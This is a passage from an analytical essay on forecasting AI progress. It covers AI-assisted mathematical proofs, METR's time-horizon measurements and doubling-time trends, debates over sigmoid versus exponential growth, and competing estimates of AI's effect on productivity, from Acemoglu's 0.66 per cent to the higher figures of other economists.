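Some of what has happened since supports him. Alpöge, who found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, tried to produce a readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. When Aaronson (2026) wrote about the October proofs the next day in *The Mathocalypse*, it seems no one had understood more than a few of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had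 worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, but she found the paper that proved it so badly written that she needed AI to read it.

But the same proofs weaken the hope that machines will do the deductions and leave the ideas to people. Moshkovitz also told Aaronson that the Unique Games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones that specialists had been using. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick was to replace a geometric space with an object from a quite different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

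Inventing a construction that makes a theorem provable is close to what Bessis called the hard part. It is too early to say whether other mathematicians will want to build on these constructions, as they did on his definitions.

In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in September, Tao worried that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians might therefore stop sharing promising ideas with each other, which would seriously damage the field however good the theorems are.

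### Why mathematics may be a special case

Few other kinds of work are as easy to check as a proof. Once someone has written it in Lean, a computer can confirm that every step follows from the ones before.

This helps in training, because developers can have a model attempt enormous numbers of proofs and reward the ones that pass, without paying anyone to mark them. Ordinary written proofs are much harder to mark automatically. When Petrov and colleagues had AI models grade the olympiad solutions, two of the three graders gave scores that were far too high, in the worst case by a factor of about 22.

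A checker also helps when people use the model. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct proof in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4 per cent, and a perfect checker will find it. Without a checker, someone who picks one of the attempts blindly will be right 5 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model often repeats the same mistake, but the advantage is still large. Checking is also why OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and fail at most of them without doing any harm.

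Some solutions can be checked without Lean. *FrontierMath*, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of open problems for which a short program can test any proposed solution. One problem is to fill a 668 by 668 grid with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a laptop can check one almost instantly.

Automatic checking has limits even in mathematics. Experts still have to make sure that the statement proved in Lean is the one they had in mind, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day. Nobody had yet confirmed the statements for the October results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

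Checking does not fully explain AI's success in mathematics. More than half of the October results came without a complete Lean proof, and the Olympiad systems of 2025 wrote their winning solutions in ordinary language. Mathematics also suits language models because a problem usually fits on a page with all the information needed, and solving it doesn't require running an experiment or waiting for a customer to reply.

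Programming has some of the same advantages, because a computer can run the code and test it. Most other work has fewer of them. A wedding planner, for example, can't hold an event thousands of times and keep only the attempts that went well. Williams suggests that we could end up with AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

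## Extending the trend in task length

Because programming is easy enough to check, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has been able to measure the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In its data, that length has doubled every few months. Forecasters who extend this trend have to give reasons to think that it will continue and that task length measures something people care about.

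### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) started from the observation that the models of early 2025 did very well on exam questions but could not reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's. They seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with knowing how to do any single step. Thomas Kwa and colleagues therefore measured how long a task each model could complete.

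The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average out at two hours.
2. Each model attempts every task six times. A program marks the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
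3. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at any task length.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This is the model's time horizon.

The curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the task's length, which one can write as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever β is. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. Its chance is 1 / (1 + ¼), or 80 per cent, on a half-hour task and 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, on an eight-hour task.

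A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

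The people METR times are also new to the task. Someone who already knows a company's software might do in twenty minutes what takes a new employee two hours, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a newcomer can do in two hours.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour. At seven months each, those doublings would take 52 months. If that trend continued, AI would have an even chance of completing month-long software tasks by the middle of 2029.

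The pace has since picked up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but it was 131 days when measured from 2023 and only 89 days when measured from 2024. In November, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, gave a doubling time of 3.6 months and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace, AI would be able to finish month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than on the original trend.

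The choice of starting year matters a lot, even for a forecast only one year ahead. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The three doubling times from January give very different figures for November 2026:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Projected horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
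| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

If a working week means about 40 hours, the middle row came closest. But METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the match may be partly luck.

Changing the tasks can change the trend even if the models stay the same. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. But progress also sped up on the old tasks, which gave a doubling time of 109 days from 2024 onwards.

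*How to game the METR plot* objects more radically that steady doubling follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve, because the curve turns each additional long task a new model solves into another step up the trend line. The objection has some merit, since a few long tasks can move the estimate a great deal. But the curve for each model does not depend on when the model came out. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the growth over time is entirely empirical. If developers had spent three years releasing models no better than GPT-4, METR's method would have produced a flat line.

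The doubling time also changes little when the human times contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but plausible errors could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, for example, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the true growth would be faster than the estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

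### The sigmoid of February 2026

No quantity can keep doubling forever. In an epidemic, the number of cases grows exponentially until the disease starts to run out of people to infect, then levels off. This S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid, and its turning point is where growth begins to slow.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and estimated its turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. They concluded that AI capabilities might plausibly level off soon, but wrote that it was "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone".

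They were right about that, and a little algebra shows why. One can write a sigmoid as

*h* = *K* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*r*(*x* − *m*)</sup>),

where *h* is the horizon at date *x*, *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the date of the turning point and *r* is the initial growth rate. Long before the turning point, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. The formula is then almost the same as

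*h* = (*K* *e*<sup>−*rm*</sup>) × *e*<sup>*rx*</sup>,

which is ordinary exponential growth. Early data can tell us *r* and the number in brackets, but that number mixes the ceiling with the date of the turning point. If we double the ceiling and move the turning point later by one doubling time, the number stays the same, and so does the early part of the curve.

We can also work out how far the sigmoid has fallen below the exponential that it began by following. As a fraction of the exponential, the gap is exactly *h*/*K*. A model that has reached 5 per cent of the ceiling is therefore 5 per cent below the exponential. Taking Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and an initial doubling time of 131 days, three possible ceilings look like this:

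| Ceiling | Gap below the exponential | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | Just passed |
| 100 hours | 5% | A year and a half away |
| 1,000 hours | 0.5% | Two years and eight months away |

METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which is too wide to detect a gap of 5 per cent, let alone tell it from one of 0.5 per cent. The data could give evidence against a ceiling just above the newest models, but could not distinguish a ceiling of 100 hours from one of 1,000 hours or from no ceiling. One reason METR gives for not fitting such curves is that small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

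Ge and colleagues got such a definite date because they chose the curve that minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. In minutes, a miss of 10 per cent on a three-hour horizon adds far more to the error than missing a five-minute horizon completely, so the last few models largely determine the curve. A sigmoid that passes close to the 2025 figures puts GPT-4's horizon at well under a minute, although METR had measured about five minutes. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledged that the two were not directly comparable, because METR had not chosen its curve to minimise that error.

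A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. Models from around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's figures at the time, so a turning point then implies a ceiling a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above this, at 289 minutes. METR had published it in December, seven weeks before the paper, but the paper's data stopped at a model from 19 November. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out the ceiling.

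The next result was harder to reconcile with the ceiling. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After correcting an error, it put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Part of the difference came from the new tasks, but raising the ceiling by 55 per cent, as much as the new tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon, brings it to only about five hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

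Ge and colleagues also made a more interesting argument, in which capability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own sigmoid, and they dated the turning point to November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. In their view, growth can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off whenever an old one slows down, and it stops when nobody finds the next one. Although METR found no slowdown by November 2026, this remains a reasonable account of how the trend could end. But we can't use it to predict when, because that depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

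### A default rule for mysterious trends

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put Ge and colleagues' sigmoid first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". It ranked ahead of forecasts that kept expecting birth rates to stop falling, and others that expected year after year that the growth of solar power would level off. Alexander wrote that Ge and colleagues had called their curve the likely future, which is stronger than what they said. He agreed that every exponential levels off eventually, but argued that this doesn't mean it will do so just when someone analyses it.

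Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand its cause. When that isn't possible, he recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He gives the example of walking past a geyser. If a sign says it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have to be passing at an extraordinary moment. An eruption in that hour is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago.

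The calculation assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. If the trend is *a* years old, it will end within *r* years only if more than *a*/(*a* + *r*) of its life is already over. The chance of that is

1 − *a*/(*a* + *r*).

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. It had a 22 per cent chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two more years and a 50 per cent chance of ending within seven.

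The rule is ambiguous because "on average" could mean the median or the mean, and Alexander uses the phrase alongside a median. His formula gives a median remaining life of seven years, but it puts so much probability on very long lives that the mean is infinite. To make the mean seven years, we can square the fraction, which gives another distribution in the same family (the Pareto distributions). The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)<sup>2</sup>, or 40 per cent instead of 22, and it has an even chance of ending within three years.

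The rule's estimate also depends on when the trend began. If we count only the faster growth since 2024, the trend was two years old in 2026 and had a 50 per cent chance of ending within two more years. If we count progress in computing since Turing's paper of 1950, the chance was under 3 per cent. The rule does not specify which starting date to use.

The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down, only when it will change. METR's doubling time shortened around 2024, so someone who applied the rule in 2023 and expected any change to be a slowdown would have been wrong.

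One of Alexander's own examples shows why knowing the causes of a trend is more useful than the rule. Pilots had been setting official airspeed records for 70 years when an American SR-71 spy plane flew at about 3,500 kilometres per hour in 1976. The rule would have given a chance of about 1 in 71 that the trend would end within a year of that flight, but no jet has beaten the record since. This does not refute the rule, because every trend that ends must end in some year. But an engineer who knew how jet engines behave at high speed, and an economist who knew what governments would pay for, could have made a better forecast.

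Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof onto people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level. He asks whether they have a model of what drives progress and, if not, why they don't accept the default. This is a fair challenge to someone whose only argument is that exponentials become sigmoids. But the default gives only limited support to people who extend the line a long way, because even the more generous version gives a 42 per cent chance that the trend will change within five years.

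### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known 2020 forecast based on the brain's computing power, predicted the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, set by Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40.

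Cotra revised this forecast within two months. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its 12-hour horizon was already half her median forecast with ten months left in the year. By early March she was working at METR and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

She did not take the 12 hours literally. METR estimated that 19 of the software engineering tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra had also seen agents write a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). These jobs would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than most people had expected.

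If the roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is comparable, Cotra's January forecast did better than she thought in March. The forecast was too low, but the result was at the top of its range, while her revised figure was more than twice the result. The comparison is rough, since METR was using new tasks and the forecast was for the end of December. Even so, the revision shows how much a single result can change a forecast. Ten months of growth from 12 hours gives about 60 hours if the doubling time is 131 days, and about 130 hours if it is 89 days. Cotra's revised figure required growth close to the faster rate, and METR's figures for November gave a slower one.

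### When the tasks get very long

The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings. At the rates METR measured in January, that is roughly a year of progress. The interval is so wide because the method needs tasks that models fail as well as tasks they pass, and METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

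Longer tasks are expensive to make, because someone has to spend a week on a week-long task to time it. They also may not be harder in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI from which models solved it, and compared these estimates with the human times. On the whole, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rose between two minutes and half an hour.

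A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore made a much smaller advance than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold and METR's chart shows the two steps as equal. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted the models' estimated ability instead of their horizons, they got almost the same line as METR. The chart may therefore be a good record of progress on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

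The tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed take at most about 30 hours, and they saw no reason to assume that each further increase in task length is equally hard to achieve. Cotra gives a reason why longer tasks might be only slightly harder. A one-hour job such as fixing a single fault is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the ones before it. But a project that takes a person a year nearly always divides into smaller jobs, just as a school test of a hundred sums is a hundred short tasks. If most long projects are like this, an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work could manage projects of any size by having some copies plan the work and others carry it out.

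The horizon might then leap from weeks to years without much improvement in the underlying model. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project rely on a shared sense of the whole that is hard to write down. Dividing up a six-month project well enough for workers who lack that sense might take two months. If models are worst at that kind of planning, progress could also fall below the trend line once tasks get that long. Either way, extending the line from a working week to a working year assumes a relation between time and difficulty that those 228 tasks are too short to test.

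### Work that needs judgement

The trend is good evidence that next year's models will complete considerably longer software tasks than this year's, provided the tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and gradable by a program. A claim about jobs would also need evidence from work that lacks these features.

METR notes that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's working day, since most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. It found similar exponential growth in several other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. AI agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when their work is scored by automatic tests.

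The speed-up since 2024 may be narrower still. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have tried to improve their models. Progress may have sped up less where answers are harder to check.

For its November update, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task was to design an evaluation of AI that METR's researchers would want to use, and the staff found none of the models' designs clearly useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.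 Both tasks need judgement about quality. It also takes time to find out whether an evaluation is well designed, because researchers have to try to learn something from its results. How well AI does such work affects how far it can take over AI research, which METR had examined earlier that month in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The results show that a model with a horizon of a week in one kind of work can still fail in another. Two tasks are too few to conclude that models will always lack judgement, particularly as the horizon for software was a few minutes in 2023. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found similar failures on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, where none of the six models she tried met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

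The writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He took estimates that extend METR's horizons to newer models using their scores on other tests, and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete in their own research. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap is between measured and extrapolated horizons, and some is between tidy and messy tasks, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

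A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons in real research were also doubling every 3.6 months, they would lag behind the estimates by a constant 18 months or so. But Naam reports that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the estimates predicted. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if the difference in growth rates lasts, the delay will get longer every month, and METR's doubling time will be the wrong one to use for research.

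## Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity

How much AI raises economic output depends not only on which tasks it can complete, but also on how much of people's work consists of those tasks, how many of them firms hand over to AI, and how much money this saves. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, estimated the last three in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists usually use it to measure technical progress.

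In Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), the economist Nick Bloom contrasted Acemoglu's figure with a far higher one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who projected growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. At 10 per cent a year, an economy becomes 2.6 times as large in a decade.

### The calculation

Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings in one part of the economy to total output. If an activity accounts for 10 per cent of the economy and its cost falls by 20 per cent, the economy can produce about 2 per cent more with the same resources. So he needed to know what share of the economy's tasks AI would affect and how much it would save on them.

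MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs. For an economy that produces $100 worth of goods and services, they work out like this:

1. Language models can help with tasks worth $20, or 20 per cent of output.
2. Using AI is worth the cost for 23 per cent of those tasks, which leaves $4.60.
3. Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of that, or $2.46.
4. AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost, or 66 cents.

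The full calculation is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535 × 0.27 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years, which is a little under 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies had tested AI on easy tasks, where the context is clear and anyone can tell whether the result is good. He lowered the estimate to about 0.55 per cent to allow for harder tasks.

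Other economists, including Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel in 2024, have put different numbers into much the same formula. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, works out three scenarios for 2030 without estimating how likely each one is. The table includes the extreme one.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
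|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Saving on each | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Gain in productivity | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 14.4% in six years |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so their 55 per cent enters the multiplication as 0.8. Their full model gives 13.4 per cent instead of 14.4.)

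Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times Acemoglu's. Replacing his inputs with theirs one at a time shows which matters most. His result of 0.66 per cent rises to 2.0 per cent with their figure for the share of tasks that AI can affect, 1.4 per cent with their figure for the share worth automating, 1.0 per cent with their figure for the saving, and 0.7 per cent with their figure for labour's share. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many tasks AI will take on, and much less about how well it will do each one.

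The 20 per cent figure also limits how high the result can go. If firms used AI for every task in that 20 per cent, and the labour for those tasks then cost nothing, the formula would give 0.20 × 0.535, or 10.7 per cent over ten years, which is about 1 per cent a year. This is only a rough ceiling, because the formula is meant for small savings. Nobody who accepts the 20 per cent figure can get near Amodei's growth rates, however good AI becomes at those tasks.

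### Inputs from 2023

The 20 per cent comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). They had people and GPT-4 judge, for each task in each American occupation, whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a worker needs without making the result worse. They estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 per cent.

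The raters were judging the models of early 2023. They were told to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year. Eloundou and colleagues said they were not predicting how language models would develop or how soon people would adopt them. Acemoglu converted the ratings into a share of the economy and used that share to estimate AI's effect on productivity over the next ten years.

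The 23 per cent comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of a different technology, computer vision, which interprets images. In one example, a bakery's five bakers spend about 6 per cent of their time checking whether ingredients have gone off. A camera and a trained program could do this, but they would save the bakery only about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the system would cost to build and run. The study found that, at the costs of the time, automation would be cost-effective for only 23 per cent of the wages that American firms spend on visual tasks.

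Unlike the bakery's camera system, a language model is trained once and sold to millions of customers, so a small firm can try it for the price of a subscription. Svanberg and colleagues wrote that automation would go faster if costs fell quickly or if vendors sold AI as a service. In an article for Brookings, some of them described two phases, an early burst of automation where it is already cost-effective and a slower phase that depends on cheaper AI or new business models. The 23 per cent figure covers only the early phase.

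Acemoglu got the saving of 27 per cent by averaging the results of two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals wrote business documents 40 per cent faster with ChatGPT, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service staff solved 14 per cent more problems per hour with an AI assistant. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

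### Erdil's objection

In March 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, criticized the whole approach in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil 2025). He redid the calculation with rounded inputs and got 0.8 per cent, which he called a reasonable estimate for a technology that one could describe as "LLMs, but better", meaning large language models that do the same things as in 2024 more cheaply and reliably. But he expected AI to learn many tasks over ten years that it could not do at all in 2024, and he thought most of the economic gains would come from those.

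Erdil gave three earlier examples of what he considered the same mistake:

- In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated how many jobs computers could take over, wrote that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer who can write rules for every contingency. Neural networks were already making this untrue.
- *Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. This fit the programs of the time, which mostly sorted pictures, flagged fraud or guessed what a customer would click on.
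- A table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 listed what AI could do. It did not mention answering questions, understanding a text, making pictures, programming or mathematics.

The examples are not equally good. Ng's article was about what AI could do "right now", so his table was wrong only if read as a forecast. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb could point out that a language model is a prediction machine, though few readers of their book about prediction would have guessed that it could write software. Frey and Osborne made the clearest mistake, but it did not make them underestimate AI's effect. They estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. A forecaster who misjudges which tasks machines will learn can overestimate the effect as easily as underestimate it.

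Erdil conceded that extrapolation often works better than his own approach for tasks that AI already does at least passably. Task lengths in programming are an example. He thinks it fails for tasks where AI still scores close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. For these he prefers to estimate how hard the task itself is, using the human brain as a guide to what it requires.

Eloundou and colleagues had found that tasks requiring scientific skill were less exposed to language models, but Erdil expected the opposite in the long run. He argued that evolution had made people very efficient at seeing and moving but not at scientific reasoning, so machines should catch up more easily in scientific reasoning. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support his prediction, as does the fact that the best models now make most of their easy mistakes when interpreting pictures.

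This is good evidence that 20 per cent was too low for a forecast to 2034, but it does not establish the right number or show that output will rise in proportion. A proof of a famous theorem, for example, adds almost nothing to GDP.

### Slow adoption

Acemoglu's best defence, which he sets out in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026), is that firms take a long time to use what AI can do. Firms must reorganise around any complicated new technology step by step, and electricity took decades to spread. Replacing a whole job also requires a reliability that AI does not yet have. He expects AI to completely replace less than 5 per cent of work in the next ten years.

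If adoption is that slow, new abilities matter less than Erdil suggests. Suppose firms need seven years on average to make full use of something AI can do. AI's effect on output in 2034 will then depend mainly on what it could do by 2027, and abilities it gains in 2033 will add little. But even then, a forecaster should base the forecast on what AI can do by 2027, whereas the ratings behind Acemoglu's 20 per cent are from 2023.

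Acemoglu also cites Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a 1997 program that could turn speech into text with 95 per cent accuracy. Consumers still got very little out of speech recognition for the next twenty years, which he blames on company takeovers, a badly chosen market and compatibility problems. These may all have mattered, but 95 per cent accuracy also means one wrong word in twenty, or fifteen mistakes in a 300-word letter. People may have ignored the program because it wasn't good enough yet. If so, the example shows that a program can score well on a test and still lack the capability people need, which is a different problem from slow adoption and one that developers can fix.

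In June 2026 Acemoglu told Fortune that he still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55 per cent over the next decade, with about 5 per cent of tasks profitably automated. He added that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and he doubted that it was near (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). His case therefore rests on doubts about what AI will be able to do, as well as on slow adoption. He and Erdil agree that the size of the gains depends on whether AI learns to do far more kinds of work, but disagree about whether it will.

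His description of what models lack has also quickly become outdated. Lichtenberg reports that he thinks they can't read a room or make non-obvious connections between distant fields. Four months later, Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's proofs did connect distant fields, at least within mathematics. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a debate in which Acemoglu wrote in October that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities". He now worries that the companies are building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. Yet his productivity estimate has not changed since 2024, even though the ten-year period it covers now starts two years later.

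### Other estimates

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's formula with a wider range of affected occupations and an adoption schedule based on how the web and cloud computing spread. It projects a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3 per cent by 2055, according to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). The 2035 figure is more than twice Acemoglu's for a similar period, even though this model also assumes slow adoption. OECD economists quoted by Conversable Economist (2025) expected gains of 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year in the United States, or very roughly 3 to 7 per cent over a decade.

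In January 2026 Anthropic produced a much higher estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) attributes a good part of the gap to Acemoglu's assumption that only 23 per cent of the tasks AI can do are worth giving to it. If a paralegal on $40 an hour saves five minutes on a draft, the firm saves $3.33, but that saving disappears if setting up the tool and checking the result takes five minutes. Anthropic doesn't reduce its estimate in this way because it reasons that people who already use its model for a task must think it worthwhile. Without this reduction, Acemoglu's result would rise from 0.66 to 2.9 per cent.

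Anthropic's reasoning is sensible for the people whose conversations it has studied but weaker for everyone else, since people who have not started using AI may have good reasons not to. When Anthropic accounted for tasks its model fails at and for delays elsewhere in the work, its estimate fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points a year, still at least ten times Acemoglu's.

Korinek and colleagues show that changing a few of Acemoglu's assumptions can greatly increase the estimated gain. Their modest scenario has nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's and gives nearly the same gain, 0.7 per cent, though in six years instead of ten. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. For this scenario, they make the share of tasks, the share worth automating and the saving each about two and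 a half to three times as large as Acemoglu does. Together these three changes multiply the result by more than twenty, though none looks absurd alone.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as evidence. But they consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because capabilities affect GDP only after long and variable delays. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline. American growth without AI would probably be about 2 per cent, so they expect AI to add at least 2 points a year, around thirty times what Acemoglu expects. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument against Amodei's figure, but it isn't enough to explain an estimate as low as 0.66 per cent.

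### Measured productivity

American workers' output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since the middle of 2022, according to Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, in Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). Brynjolfsson put growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent. He told Fortune (2026) that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

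If AI had caused the whole increase from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent, it would be adding 0.7 points every year, which is as much as Acemoglu expects in ten. (The comparison is not exact. As RAND explains, output per hour also rises when firms simply buy more equipment, and total factor productivity does not. Syverson notes that total factor productivity has followed a similar pattern, however.)

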